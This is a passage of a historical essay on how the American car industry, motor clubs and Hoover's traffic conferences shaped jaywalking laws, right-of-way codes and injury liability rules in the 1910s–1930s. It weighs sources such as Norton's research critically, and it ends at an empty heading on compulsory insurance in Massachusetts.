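Ridicule could make people feel foolish about crossing in the wrong place, but motorists needed numbers to show that pedestrians were to blame for the deaths. John Hertz, president of Chicago's Yellow Cab Company, said in 1922 that his company feared the jaywalker "worse than the anarchist". In 1923 the Chicago Motor Club began buying space in the *Chicago Tribune* for a series called "Traffic Talks", which claimed that the "reckless pedestrian" caused "almost 90%" of collisions between cars and people. The fiftieth talk ran in September 1924, about a year after the second. The club also set up an accident prevention department to collect and interpret statistics.

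A figure like this depends heavily on what the person counting regards as a fault. Cobb understood this and called accident figures "a matter of the viewpoint of the statistician". Suppose a car travelling at twenty-five miles an hour hits a man stepping off the curb in the middle of a block. The person counting would blame the pedestrian if they thought crossing there was reckless in itself, or the driver if they thought drivers should go slowly enough to stop for people in the road. Chicago's law still let pedestrians cross anywhere in 1926, so unless nearly all of them had been careless in other ways, the club could reach a very high figure only by blaming some of them for doing something legal.

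Stockholm's accident reports blamed pedestrians for 85 per cent of accidents between cars and people on foot in 1914, but blamed drivers for 70 per cent of them in 1927, according to *Controlling walking in Stockholm during the inter-war period* (Emanuel, 2019). Some of the change may have been real, since reported accidents more than tripled over those years and many drivers must have been inexperienced. But behaviour is unlikely to have changed that much in thirteen years. The people assigning blame had probably changed their standards too, in the opposite direction from the American press.

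### The car makers' news service

The national campaign followed soon after the Cincinnati vote on speed governors. In December 1923 Charles Price, a safety expert, told the industry that the accident problem was "still in the formative stage" and was waiting for some group to take the lead. George Graham of the National Automobile Chamber of Commerce, whose members included every major car maker except Ford, accepted the challenge. In February 1924 he complained that newspapers listed "Automobile Deaths" whether or not the driver was responsible. His objection was fair, because a count of people killed by cars doesn't show who was careless, but he also said that the driver was often "a much-to-be-pitied victim".

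His solution was an accident news service. The chamber sent newspapers blank forms for reporters to fill in when they covered an accident. It then collected the completed forms, drew its own conclusions about who was at fault, and sent the newspapers statistics and proposals for preventing accidents. Graham hoped to make each newspaper a "clearing house" for the industry's safety suggestions. A trade journal wrote that the real purpose was to get the press to treat car accidents "more fairly".

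Before the first forms had come back, Graham announced that pedestrians were at fault in most accidents. A central collection of accident reports could have been useful, whoever paid for it, but his announcement makes it hard to see the service as an honest attempt to find out who was at fault. It does not prove that the figures were wrong. Car makers were also supplying the evidence in a dispute over their own product. The same concern has returned now that robotaxi companies hold much of the data on their own crashes.

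Norton told KCUR that the chamber also turned the reports into professionally written articles that newspapers could print for free, but his 2007 article mentions only statistics and proposals. Either way, the offer must have appealed to editors who were short of staff and had no national figures of their own.

Some newspapers had other reasons to be friendly. Roy Chapin, a founder of the Hudson Motor Company, recalled that in about 1910 the *Chicago Tribune* refused to print the names of cars, so all the local dealers withdrew their advertising. The paper soon "promised to do almost anything" to get it back. The *Washington Star* often ran AAA articles word for word under its own reporters' names. This influence had limits, though. In 1927 a *Tribune* editorial writer suggested that a person condemned as a jaywalker was more likely to be "a fairly alert frontiersman trusting to his instincts".

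### What a count of newspaper articles can show

Norton tested Cobb's impression of a new fashion by searching the digital archives of the *Washington Post*, the *Chicago Tribune*, the *Los Angeles Times*, the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*. He found 119 articles that used some form of "jaywalker" in all the years through 1922, and 124 in 1924 alone.

The rise is too steep to dismiss, and it fits what Cobb noticed at the time. But the word was still rare in 1924, as Norton himself says, appearing in about one article per newspaper every two weeks. He thinks its growing use reflects a similar increase in a much larger group of articles that blamed pedestrians without using it. That is a reasonable guess, but the search did not count those articles.

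It also can't show that the news service caused the increase. Norton gives no figure for 1923, so the increase may have started before the chamber sent out its first form. Some of it probably did, since New York's 600,000 cards and the first "Traffic Talks" date from that year. The argument in Los Angeles over its new ordinance in late 1924 would also have added articles, and newspapers were paying more attention to traffic in general by then.

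The count also doesn't distinguish articles that defended pedestrians from articles that blamed them. Cobb's protest in the *New York Times* used the word "jaywalking", so it presumably adds one to the total for 1924. The total through 1922 may also make the word look newer than it was, because none of the five newspapers comes from Kansas City or Cincinnati, where reporters had been writing about jaywalkers for years. A stronger test would sample ordinary accident reports from before and after 1924 and record whom each one blamed.

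### Resistance, and two insults that failed

Cobb had been defending pedestrians for years. In 1919 he argued that confining them to street corners might give selfish drivers "too great a sense of proprietorship in the highway", as Norton recounts. In 1924 he suspected that much of the blame placed on jaywalkers was "but a smoke screen, to hide motordom's own shortcomings", and that it was also meant to reduce pedestrians' legal rights. Graham's speech in February supported this suspicion, perhaps more strongly than Cobb knew.

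Oscar Wolff, the Chicago coroner who had clashed with the motor club, blamed fast drivers for killing children and wanted his "war on speed" to "give the pedestrians a chance". But he also told parents to keep their children out of the roadway, and in July 1924 the *Tribune* ran a story headlined "Keep the Children Off the Streets, Coroner Urges". As coroner, he dealt with the bodies, and his advice was sensible. But each such warning also made it a little more normal to leave the street to cars.

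Other people tried to apply the insult to drivers instead. In 1922 a St. Louis man complained that people talked about jay walkers "to console jay drivers". An editorial writer at the *Washington Post* called the jay driver the greater menace in 1923, and two years later a sketch called "The Jay Driver" amused audiences at Chicago variety houses. Even the AAA joined in, because it feared that the worst drivers would bring stricter rules on all the others. In 1922 it offered $25 for the best name for the driving equivalent of a jaywalker. F. B. Simpson of Cedar Rapids, Iowa, won with "flivverboob", from "flivver", slang for a cheap car. The National Safety Council put the word on posters for some months, and then it mostly disappeared.

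Merriam-Webster says it is unclear why "jay driver" died out while "jaywalker" survived. Norton offers two reasons. "Jay driver" had no backer as powerful as the car industry, and the insult did not suit motorists. People could call them cold-hearted or selfish, but "jay" meant a simpleton or bumpkin, and a car made its driver look powerful and modern.

The second reason needs some adjustment, since "jay" had once suited drivers well. *Jaywalkers, Jayhawkers, Jay-Towns and Jays* documents dozens of examples of "jay driver" from before 1912, nearly all aimed at people who kept to the wrong side of the road or otherwise drove clumsily. By the 1920s the main complaint was that drivers went too fast and killed people, and "jay" was much too mild for that. "Flivverboob" was worse, because it sounded like a joke and left out drivers of expensive cars.

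People probably also adopted the word "jaywalking" for a more practical reason. Critics of drivers already had "road hog", "speed maniac" and "joy rider", and the police could charge a bad driver with speeding. Crossing in the middle of a block had no name because until recently it had just been walking, so anyone who wanted to forbid it needed a word, and "jaywalking" already existed.

### Whether the car industry invented jaywalking

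Kansas City was arresting jaywalkers by 1912, Washington had jaywalking rules by 1913, and Cincinnati followed in 1917, all before the car makers' news service existed. The popular version of this history still credits the industry with nearly everything. Vox's *The forgotten history of how automakers invented the crime of "jaywalking"* traces today's rules to an aggressive campaign by car groups and manufacturers in the 1920s, but its headline is wrong to say that automakers invented the crime.

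Motorists' role in those early laws is harder to determine. Norton told KCUR that automobile clubs were anxious because judges held drivers liable for hitting pedestrians, who had a right to be in the road. This gave the clubs a motive. A Washington newspaper reported in June 1912 that local motorists were very interested in the Kansas City ordinance, and that its main advantage was making things safer for drivers. But the press reports of that year credit the city council and the police, and none mentions a car manufacturer. Some support came from people with no obvious connection to the car trade. In 1912, W. S. Witham, a well-known Atlanta banker, asked his city to regulate jay walkers as well as cars.

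Norton's claim is more careful than the headline: he writes that people who wanted cars in the streets "discovered, reinvented, and promoted" an obscure Midwestern expression. The evidence for promotion is good, especially for Chicago in 1923 and the news service in 1924. It is weaker for the safety weeks, where local safety councils, police and Scouts did most of the visible work and motor clubs were one influence among several. Many of these people simply wanted fewer deaths, and they could have arrived at the motor clubs' advice on their own, since telling people to cross at corners was easier than slowing down every car.

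Research on other countries both supports Norton's account and complicates it. *Reckless Walking Must Be Discouraged* (Davies, 1989), published eighteen years before Norton's article, describes a similar reversal in Canada. In 1910 the premier of Ontario said that a car must get out of a pedestrian's way "even if he is standing still". By 1916 a contributor to the *Canadian Motorist* was calling for a change in pedestrians' "parochial, or colonial, or wayback attitude", an insult close to "jay". The children killed in Toronto around 1930 included toddlers. In those years the Ontario Safety League was urging children to prevent accidents by "abstaining from contributory negligence" (the legal term for carelessness by the injured person), according to Brock University's *Policy-makers tune out Toronto's human roadkill* (2018).

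The idea of a single motoring campaign fits Stockholm less well. Its police chief from 1918 to 1930, Gustaf Hårleman, wanted pedestrians kept out of the roadway and fined if they disobeyed, and he worked with the Royal Automobile Club on new rules. City councillors repeatedly refused to approve the fines. But in 1926 Hårleman also proposed lowering the speed limit from 35 to 30 kilometres an hour, and the next year he asked for a rule making drivers yield to people crossing mid-block. The automobile club attacked that plan, and he had to weaken it. Emanuel concludes that he was not "running the errands of the car lobby". The city still had its own version of the jaywalker. Motorists called pedestrians "giddy geese", and a 1936 safety brochure featured a scatterbrained hen named Laura.

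Emanuel accepts that pedestrians lost ground almost everywhere between the wars, but disputes that motorists and the authorities worked together to cause it. He cites Tomás Errázuriz's research on Santiago, Chile, where official efforts to educate pedestrians largely failed and people gave way mainly because they feared for their lives. American pedestrians had the same fear, which would have pushed many of them to the sidewalk even without campaigns that printed cards and hired clowns.

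Fear alone did not produce a law, however. Moran (2006) explains in *Crossing the road in Britain, 1931–1976* that several attempts to police pedestrians in Britain failed, and that few legal limits on crossing the road exist there. British streets also filled with cars, so heavy traffic does not necessarily lead to a jaywalking law. This strongly supports Norton's view that the American outcome depended on who organised and argued for it.

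Many Americans never fully accepted that outcome either, and in 1930 plenty of them still crossed wherever they thought it was safe. Norton's *Persistent pedestrianism* (2019) describes groups who resented and resisted the car's growing priority from the 1920s into the 1960s.

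## How the new rules on yielding became law

Ridicule made some people hesitate to cross mid-block, but it didn't give drivers the legal right of way. Cities that tried to control pedestrians by law in the 1910s and early 1920s mostly failed. Some cities began painting crosswalk lines in 1915, and many more did so after 1920, but Norton found that most pedestrians ignored them. When New York's police commissioner turned against mid-block crossing in 1915, the *New York Times* replied that any attempt to arrest pedestrians would be "silly and intolerable".

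Judges were another obstacle. A Chicago municipal judge ruled in 1913 that the streets "belong to the city, not to the automobilists", and the judge who struck down Joliet's crossing rules eight years later took a similar view despite the huge growth in traffic. Police who made an arrest therefore risked annoying the public and giving a judge the chance to throw out the rule.

Los Angeles had the same trouble. Its police ordered pedestrians not to walk in the roadway except to cross it, and not to cross intersections diagonally, with no apparent effect. The Automobile Club of Southern California then paid for painted crossings and signs reading "Jay Walking Prohibited by Order—Police Department", although the term did not appear in the city's traffic code. People largely ignored those too. Norton told Hill (2025), in *Walk don't walk actually just don't walk*, that the city had experimented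 with regulating pedestrians before its famous 1925 ordinance. The ordinance's promoters believed it succeeded where the signs had failed.

### A car dealer, a graduate student and a city council

In 1922 the automobile club and other groups with a stake in the city's traffic formed the Los Angeles Traffic Commission, a private association despite its name. Streetsblog USA's *Why Americans Don’t Walk* (2025) describes it as a club of influential businessmen, most of them in the car trade. Norton adds that the electric railways had representatives on it, though motoring groups dominated. The commission's head, Paul Hoffman, owned the largest Studebaker dealership in the country.

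The commission hired Miller McClintock in July 1924 to solve the traffic problem. He was twenty-nine, a former college English teacher who was finishing a doctorate in municipal government at Harvard and spending the summer watching traffic in different cities. He drafted an ordinance that he hoped cities across the country would copy. The city council approved it in November, and it took effect just after midnight on 24 January 1925.

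Streetsblog USA argues that Hoffman commissioned the ordinance to sell more cars and that he said so, though the article does not quote him. The motive is plausible, since a dealer had good reason to worry about traffic jams and public anger over deaths. But it does not explain why elected councillors voted for the ordinance or why the electric railways had joined the commission. Streetcars also ran late when people and cars blocked the road.

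As the article also points out, nobody held a referendum, but cities seldom put traffic rules to a vote. When Cincinnati did so in 1923, the car trade won easily. Los Angeles had an unusually large number of drivers, so it is far from clear that its voters would have rejected the ordinance. The episode does show how much a well-organised private group could do by handing a council a finished text.

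### What walkers and drivers had to do

McClintock told the press that the old common-law equality of walkers and drivers had to give way to "the requirements of modern transportation". He proposed replacing that principle with fixed rules on who had to yield.

Downtown, pedestrians had to obey the traffic signals and cross only in crosswalks. Anyone who crossed elsewhere risked a fine. Where there was no signal, a pedestrian in a crosswalk could raise a hand, and oncoming drivers had to stop.

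In return for giving up the rest of the street, pedestrians gained the right under the ordinance to make drivers stop at busy corners. The equal-rights rule had never given them that right. Metro Primary Resources' *January 24*, an entry in a calendar of local transit history, traces the city's mid-block pedestrian signals to the same code. Those signals would have spared some people a walk to the corner.

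The new rules also required a legal definition of a crosswalk, since people could not stay inside one without knowing its boundaries. A 1920s ordinance from nearby Anaheim, reproduced in the newspaper archive YoreAnaheim, defined it by extending the lines of the sidewalk across the intersection, so a crosswalk could exist without any paint. The ordinance described a crosswalk as a part of the road "used in common by pedestrian and vehicular traffic". Only a safety zone, a separate marked area, was reserved for pedestrians.

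The raised hand was the weakest part of the bargain, because it worked only if a driver saw it and chose to stop. Robotaxi makers have to design the car to recognise a raised hand, but a pedestrian cannot check a driver's face before stepping out.

### Whistles before fines

The ordinance's supporters had learned from the useless signs, and they persuaded the city to delay general enforcement while they taught people the rules. E. B. Lefferts of the automobile club ran the campaign. His club distributed leaflets with help from the police and local oil companies. For a week before enforcement started, all the city's radio stations carried nightly talks on the subject, so that, as Lefferts put it, "the radio audience had no escape".

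The club also proposed a bond issue to build pedestrian tunnels near schools. Voters approved it, and the club surveyed the neighbourhoods and picked the first forty sites. The tunnels protected children from cars, and Lefferts was also pleased that they "expedited vehicular movement", since drivers no longer had to wait for children to cross.

When police began to enforce the rules, they mostly tried to embarrass offenders by blowing whistles at them and ordering them back to the curb. This kept most cases away from judges who might have struck down the ordinance. Police did arrest some people, however. Streetsblog USA dates the first arrest to two o'clock on the first morning and gives the fine as $5. At least two pedestrians went to jail after fighting back when officers whistled at them. A newspaper item of the period, *Ridicule Is Real Jay-Walking Cure*, put the usual fine for deliberate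 defiance at a dollar.

After months of warnings, the police became stricter. A *Chicago Tribune* reporter who looked at the results in the winter of 1925–26 wrote that pedestrians now followed traffic signals just as drivers did, and that police were arresting jaywalkers.

Norton gives most of the credit to the publicity. He may be right, but within a year the city had introduced a new legal text, more systematic policing and a way for pedestrians to stop traffic, as well as the radio talks. Lefferts admitted that pedestrian control was not especially hard to sell to a "motor-minded" population. One visiting reporter's impression is also weak evidence of how thousands of people behaved, particularly on streets with no policeman. Still, officials elsewhere wanted a method that worked, and in 1927 Lefferts explained his to a National Safety Council convention in Chicago, a city that had struggled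 to control its own pedestrians.

### Hoover's conferences take up the rules

Herbert Hoover's first national safety conference met in December 1924, between the Los Angeles council's vote and the day the ordinance took effect. The delegates complained mainly that traffic laws differed from place to place. For example, the speed limit in open country was twenty-five miles an hour in New Hampshire and forty-five in Florida, while Montana had no fixed limit.

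A group of organisations had already tried to fix this in January 1920, when it published the Joint Committee on Uniform Vehicle Laws' *Proposed Uniform Vehicle Law* (1920) and asked states to adopt as much of it as they could. The committee said it had considered the interests of road builders, road users, vehicle manufacturers and pedestrians. Hoover's conference had the prestige of a cabinet secretary and a much larger network of supporters. In 1925 Hoover appointed a committee to write a model code, a draft law that states could copy.

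The committee published the resulting Uniform Vehicle Code in January 1926. It consisted of three proposed laws, on vehicle registration, drivers' licences and the rules of the road. Nearly a thousand delegates, including official representatives of forty-three states, met in Washington that March to discuss it. Hoover told them that the streets "belong to all of the people and to no one special class", according to the proceedings of the National Conference on Street and Highway Safety (1926). The delegates endorsed the code after making many changes, none of them to its pedestrian clause.

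The delegates did, however, pass a much sterner recommendation about pedestrians. Collisions with pedestrians already made up 60 per cent of fatal traffic accidents and were increasing faster than other fatal accidents. The delegates wanted city pedestrians "instructed, urged and required" to keep to crossing places and safety zones, and courts to fine those who disobeyed. They also wanted motorists to allow pedestrians "safe and dignified use" of those places.

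Hoover had some evidence that better laws saved lives. A study he had just received put the accident hazard 25 to 30 per cent lower in states with modern motor-vehicle laws, and New York had recorded a 10 per cent fall in accidents in the first year of its new law. He acknowledged that the effect of legislation was hard to isolate because so many things affected accidents. His figures are also weak evidence about pedestrian rules, because the laws covered many other subjects. A state could have reduced accidents by refusing licences to incompetent drivers without changing how anyone crossed the road.

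### Who wrote the code

The National Conference on Street and Highway Safety's *Report of the Committee on Uniformity of Laws and Regulations* (1926) lists thirty-four committee members. Ten were public officials, including the police chief of Grand Rapids and Baltimore's police commissioner. Others came from insurance companies, electric railways, a locomotive engineers' union and the American Bar Association. Only five came from motor clubs, a truck maker or a taxi company. M. O. Eldridge, the former motor-club executive who wanted Washington's police to send jaywalkers back to the curb, served on the committee as the city's traffic director.

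Motor clubs held the positions most directly involved in drafting the text, although the car industry did not dominate the committee numerically. The committee's secretary came from the American Automobile Association. Its legislative draftsman, J. Allen Davis, was a lawyer for the Automobile Club of Southern California, which had organised the campaign in Los Angeles. Gurney Newlin, another Los Angeles lawyer, was also a member and chaired a related committee for the national body that drafts uniform state laws. Nobody is listed as a representative of pedestrians, and two women are listed with only their home towns.

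Ten associations helped the Commerce Department organise and finance the conference. They included the car makers' trade association, the motor clubs' federation and the taxicab owners, along with railways, insurers and the National Safety Council. By late 1932 the conference's chairman was Roy Chapin, the Hudson Motor Company founder who had once recalled how Chicago's car dealers tamed the *Tribune*. He held the post because he was Secretary of Commerce.

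Even so, the pedestrian clause was milder than the Los Angeles ordinance. In business and residential districts, drivers had to yield to anyone on foot in a marked crosswalk, or in the unmarked continuation of a sidewalk at the end of a block. The code did not forbid crossing in the middle of a block, but pedestrians who crossed outside these places had to yield to vehicles. At intersections controlled by an officer or signal, people followed the directions given.

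The committee did not explain this choice. Its members may have thought that a ban would be hard to justify in small towns, or that legislators would resist it. The motor clubs did not get everything from the state code that one of them had already won in Los Angeles.

### One woman, three sets of rules

Suppose a woman wants to cross in the middle of a downtown block. A car is coming towards her, and there is no policeman or signal nearby.

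In most cities in 1915, neither a pedestrian crossing the street nor a driver automatically had to yield. Both had an equal right to the road and had to take reasonable care, but drivers had to take more because a car could do more harm. A pedestrian could step into the street if there was time, and drivers had to watch for her. If they collided, a court decided who had been careless. Kansas City already had a local law against crossing this way, but few other cities did.

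In downtown Los Angeles in 1925, pedestrians were not allowed to cross the street between corners, so cars had the right of way there. At a corner without a signal, drivers had to stop for a pedestrian who raised a hand in the crosswalk.

Under the 1926 model code, a pedestrian may cross in the middle of the block but must yield to cars. At the corner, drivers must yield to the pedestrian, who does not need to raise a hand.

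The difference between a ban and a duty to yield matters most on a quiet street. With no cars nearby, the woman's crossing is illegal in downtown Los Angeles but legal under the model code. The difference matters much less on a busy street, and faster traffic made the duty to yield more restrictive even when its wording stayed the same. At four feet a second, she needs seven and a half seconds to cross a thirty-foot road. In that time a car covers 110 feet at ten miles an hour, a common city limit before the war, and 220 feet at twenty. At the higher speed she therefore needs a gap twice as long to avoid making anyone slow down, and she may never get one on a crowded downtown street.

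Drivers still had obligations in the middle of the block. The 1926 draft prohibited driving at any speed that endangered a person's life, and a driver going unlawfully fast lost "any right of way" the section would otherwise have given him. The second rule comes from a clause about two vehicles meeting at an intersection, so a court might not have applied it to a pedestrian. By 1930 the code also required drivers to go slowly enough to stop before hitting people who were following the rules and taking ordinary care, so a pedestrian who had stepped out without yielding could not count on that protection.

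### How the codes spread

Hoover did not want Congress to regulate traffic. At the end of the 1926 conference he praised "government by stimulation of the local community", and the delegates agreed to act as organising committees in their own states. Each legislature would then have a ready-made bill and a group of local people asking for it.

Pennsylvania and Minnesota passed laws based on the code in 1927, and Delaware followed in 1929. By April 1930, about half the states had adopted the code in whole or large part, or had used it to revise their existing laws, according to the National Conference on Street and Highway Safety's *Report of the Committee on Uniform Traffic Regulation* (1930). *Uniform Traffic Laws*, a conference pamphlet from about late 1932, puts the total at thirty-four of the forty-eight states.

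That figure comes from the organisation promoting the code, and it includes states that had merely revised their laws "in harmony" with it. It also counts the code as a whole, so it does not show how many states had copied the pedestrian clause. But according to the pamphlet, the states that revised their laws in 1931 followed the text very closely.

The governors it quotes give little sign that they were thinking about pedestrians. Pennsylvania's Gifford Pinchot said the main advantages of the vehicle title rules were a smaller market for stolen cars and cheaper theft insurance. Minnesota's Floyd Olson stressed travel between states. Delaware's Douglass Buck credited public sentiment created by safety campaigners, officials and "those engaged in motor vehicle sales". The new rule on who must yield was thus part of a large package of measures on number plates, licences, brakes and headlights.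 Legislators had plenty of reasons to vote for the package, and a legislator who cared about pedestrians could point to their new priority at corners.

Cities got a separate model, the Model Municipal Traffic Ordinance, first published in August 1928. Another conference committee studied the traffic ordinances of a hundred American cities and wrote the model in 1927 and 1928. William Metzger of Detroit, later listed as a director of the American Automobile Association, chaired that committee. He also chaired the committee of well over a hundred members that revised both models in 1930. Its members included McClintock, who by then directed a traffic research bureau at Harvard, and men from General Motors and Packard. Davis was again the legislative draftsman.

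The number of cities that adopted the municipal ordinance is less clear. The 1930 report gives it as "a substantial number", and the later pamphlet as "numerous". New Jersey and Wisconsin put most of the ordinance's provisions into state law, which made them apply in every town at once. In California, more than sixty cities adopted a uniform ordinance based on the one in Los Angeles.

Streetsblog USA calls the Los Angeles law the ancestor of jaywalking laws nationwide. That fairly describes its influence in California, and Norton agrees that it became a model for cities elsewhere. But several cities had passed bans before 1925, and the state code treated mid-block crossing differently. The most visible link between Los Angeles and the national codes is the people who worked on them.

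### What cities could no longer decide

Uniform rules left cities less free to set their own. Lawyers call this pre-emption, which means that a higher level of government removes a lower one's power to make rules on a subject.

Before the model code, a state traffic law did not necessarily override city ordinances. A lower court struck down Columbus's speed ordinance after deciding that Ohio's law did, but the state's Court of Appeals reversed that decision in June 1923. Sayre wrote for the court that the Ohio constitution allowed the city to forbid unreasonable speed, so the driver's conviction stood. The court did not decide whether the council could also pass a second part of the ordinance, which resembled the state statute, so a city lawyer could still be unsure how far local rules might go.

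The code was meant to remove such doubts. It denied local authorities any power to alter its speed limits or pass a rule "contrary to the provisions of this act", apart from listed exceptions. A note on vehicle sizes and weights explains how a legislature could prevent cities from setting stricter limits. If state law set only a maximum, a city might still set a stricter one, but it could not forbid what state law expressly declared lawful. The speed section similarly stated which speeds were presumed lawful as well as which were presumed unlawful.

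The exceptions for speed mostly let cities raise limits, not lower them. A city could raise the limit on a main through road if it made vehicles on the side streets stop before entering. The January 1926 draft capped the increase at ten miles an hour, but the March conference removed that cap. Cities could set their own limits in parks, but elsewhere they could not go below the state limits, which rose within a few years.

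| District | Draft, January 1926 | After the March 1926 conference | Revised code, 1930 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 15 mph | 15 mph, or 20 with signals or traffic officers | 20 mph |
| Residential | 20 mph | 20 mph | 25 mph |
| Open country | 35 mph | 35 mph | 45 mph |

Drivers could lawfully exceed the 1930 speed figures when it was safe, but faced heavier penalties for exceeding them when it was not. A city that wanted to return to a limit of ten miles an hour would have needed the legislature's permission. A local law requiring speed governors, like the one Cincinnati's voters rejected in 1923, would probably have needed permission too if it held cars below a speed that the state allowed.

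The 1930 revision also moved rules on pedestrians' rights and duties from the municipal model into the state code. Cities kept control of parking, one-way streets and the location of crosswalks. A council could still help pedestrians by marking more crosswalks, but it could not give them priority over cars mid-block without contradicting the state code. It is less clear whether a council could ban mid-block crossing. A city lawyer could have argued that such a ban added to the duty to yield without contradicting it.

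Still, there was a strong case for uniformity. In many states a yellow light meant only caution, while the code required drivers to stop for it if they safely could. A visitor who had learned one meaning could easily hit someone relying on the other. It was also unfair to arrest people for breaking a rule that changed at the town line. These arguments are more convincing for signals and hand signs, which work only if everyone reads them the same way, than for a low speed limit on a crowded street, which a city could have posted. State governments now face a similar choice over robotaxis and delivery robots, whose operators would also rather not follow different rules in every town.

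### What people did in the street

Neither side fully followed the new rules. Norton reports that Los Angeles pedestrians rarely used their right to stop cars with a raised hand. Just after the ordinance took effect, the *Los Angeles Times* observed that "no pedestrian believed" drivers would obey, so nobody tried it or got hurt. By December 1925, police officials in Washington were complaining that pedestrians ignored the traffic rules.

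A pedestrian who crossed in the wrong place risked a whistle, a fine or a serious injury, while a driver who ignored a raised hand usually risked very little, since the pedestrian would step back. On busy streets, then, the driver's new priority between corners needed little enforcement, but the pedestrian's priority at the corner depended on a policeman or a considerate driver.

The 1930 revision also limited that second priority. Drivers no longer had to yield to pedestrians at an uncontrolled crosswalk if the authorities had provided a pedestrian tunnel or overhead crossing there.

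Norton concludes that most pedestrians gave way where drivers seemed unlikely to stop, and otherwise kept crossing wherever they thought it was safe. He does not say how many people did each, and the balance must have varied from street to street. Older habits lasted longest in residential neighbourhoods. Around 1960 the writer Jane Jacobs was impressed by how much pedestrian life she still found in the streets of Boston's North End.

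## Who paid for injuries: fault, insurance and strict liability

Traffic codes set out who had to yield, and motor clubs and coroners argued over who was to blame for accidents, but neither the codes nor the argument determined who paid for an injury. When newspapers were blaming jaywalkers for most accidents, a pedestrian who had broken a crossing rule could still persuade a jury to make the car's owner pay. Even a pedestrian who had obeyed every rule and won in court might collect nothing because the driver had no money.

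Street rules also affected who paid for injuries. In most states, courts hearing damages claims treated breaking a criminal statute as negligence in itself, and in the others a jury could weigh it as evidence, according to *Changing Rules of Liability in Automobile Accident Litigation*, a 1936 article by Richard Nixon, then a law student at Duke. Where judges gave city ordinances the same weight, a pedestrian hit while crossing illegally could lose a claim worth thousands of dollars, even if the police seldom fined anyone for jaywalking. So the New York magistrate Bruce Cobb had some reason to suspect in 1924 that people who complained about jaywalkers also wanted to reduce pedestrians' legal rights.

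### What an injured pedestrian had to prove

In early cases, lawyers for injured people asked the courts to treat drivers of "devil wagons" like keepers of vicious dogs, who had to pay for any harm their dogs did, however careful they had been. The courts refused and applied ordinary negligence law, under which a driver was liable only if it was proved that he or she had failed to take reasonable care.

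The injured person generally had to prove both the driver's carelessness and his own care. Elsbree and Roberts (1928), in *Compulsory Insurance Against Motor Vehicle Accidents*, thought this was often close to impossible. Accidents happened quickly, and witnesses testified about them years later. If the victim had died, there might be no evidence left that the driver had been careless, and courts generally did not presume that the victim had been careful.

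Under the rule of contributory negligence, an injured person who was even slightly at fault recovered nothing. Its defenders also made a moral argument for it. Cooley (1941), in *Problems in Contributory Negligence*, quotes the legal scholar Francis Bohlen's view that requiring people to take better care of others than those others took of themselves would burden business and deprive the public of self-reliance. Cooley doubted that isolated lawsuits had much effect on how people behaved. He also thought that a court hearing one dispute was badly placed to decide how society should handle thousands of similar accidents. His second point is stronger, because a judge in a single case could not find out how many victims went unpaid or what it would cost to pay them.

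Before cars appeared, judges had already softened the rule by letting a careless plaintiff recover from someone who had acted recklessly or had the "last clear chance" to avoid the accident. If a man walked into the road while reading a newspaper and a driver with plenty of time to stop hit him, a court could treat the driver's later failure as the real cause and award the man full damages. Most states applied the last clear chance doctrine even if the driver had not seen the man but should have. Nixon found that lawyers used it effectively on behalf of jaywalkers.

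This exception made the law less harsh, but an injured person still recovered either full damages or none. By 1936, statutes in Georgia, Tennessee, Mississippi and Wisconsin allowed courts to divide the loss according to fault in every kind of negligence case. Judges elsewhere said they had no way to compare one person's carelessness with another's, but Nixon pointed out that they already did so in other branches of the law.

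### What juries did

Many jurors seem to have ignored these refinements. Charles Price, the safety expert who urged the car industry in December 1923 to take the lead on accidents, complained that month that the average juror's policy was "to make the automobile owner pay, irrespective of responsibility for the particular accident". Norton quotes him as evidence that juries favoured pedestrians. Some judges did too. One in Detroit admitted in 1926 that "his sympathies were always with the pedestrian".

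Price gave the industry's view, and the available figures suggest that he exaggerated. A survey of courts in four cities, which Nixon cites, found that plaintiffs won about two-thirds of verdicts. That is a high share, but owners won the other third, so they did not always have to pay regardless of the facts. The figure does not measure bias well either, because people with hopeless claims may have given up before trial.

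Judges could also keep a case from the jury by ordering a verdict for the driver when the evidence clearly showed that the plaintiff had been careless, much as the trial judge had done in the Newark pedestrian's case before the high court reversed him. Fixed rules of conduct made this easier. In a 1927 case about a railway crossing, Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes of the US Supreme Court wrote that a motorist who could not otherwise tell whether a train was coming should get out of his car to look. Under that standard, a motorist who stayed in his seat would have little chance of reaching a jury. In 1934 the same court declined to apply it, and Justice Benjamin Cardozo urged caution about turning standards of behaviour into rigid rules. Nixon saw this as part of a wider trend of returning more questions of fault to juries.

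Judge Ulman of Baltimore reported that jurors who thought both sides were at fault might ignore the instruction to give the plaintiff nothing and award him a reduced sum instead. They were in effect applying the proportional rule that most legislatures had not passed, though an injured person could not rely on a jury to do this.

When a careless driver had no money, courts also looked for an owner who did. Under the "family purpose" doctrine, courts in some states held a father who kept a car for his family's enjoyment responsible when his son drove it carelessly on an outing of his own. New York's highest court thought this absurd, since nobody would apply the same rule to a set of golf clubs. But even courts that rejected the doctrine stretched the ordinary rule that employers are responsible for their employees. Maine's Supreme Court told one owner that he could not "shuffle [himself]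 down to the bottom of the pack as a mere passenger". In each case, the court could pass a careless driver's fault on to the owner, but such a driver is harder to find in a car that drives itself.

### Drivers who could not pay

Even a sympathetic jury could not help an injured person collect from a driver who had no property or insurance. Elsbree and Roberts reported estimates that no more than 20 per cent of American car owners had liability insurance, and probably no more than half did even in the largest cities. They also cited an estimate that a quarter of injured people with a legal right to damages failed to collect because the person responsible could not pay, though they thought this might be too high, and nobody had good national figures. Still, a Massachusetts legislative committee had found the same problem in its state, where cars killed or injured more than 20,000 people a year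 and only about 30 per cent of registered cars were insured.

In 1925 Connecticut and Massachusetts adopted different remedies. Connecticut passed a financial responsibility law, which required some drivers to prove that they could pay for harm. According to PropertyCasualty360's *A condensed history of personal auto insurance* (2023), anyone involved in an accident that caused death, injury or more than $100 of property damage had to show that they could pay claims of at least $10,000 for death or injury and $1,000 for property. *A Practical Automobile Insurance Plan*, a newspaper article of the period, describes the law more narrowly, with the motor vehicle commissioner able to demand an insurance policy, bond or deposit from people convicted of offences such as racing or taking a car without the owner's permission.

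The main attraction of Connecticut's law was that most careful drivers never had to buy insurance. *Motor Vehicle Safety-Responsibility Legislation*, a paper in the proceedings of an actuarial society, argued that dangerous drivers would "tend to classify themselves" over the years, so the state could leave everyone else alone. Meanwhile, their first victims bore the losses. Elsbree and Roberts said that a related New Hampshire law, passed in 1927, acted only after the harm was done, and the same objection applies to Connecticut's. By the early 1930s seventeen states had financial responsibility laws of some kind. The usual type, which took bad or non-paying drivers off the road, affected less than one per cent of drivers, according to a Columbia University committee.

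### Compulsory insurance in Massachusetts

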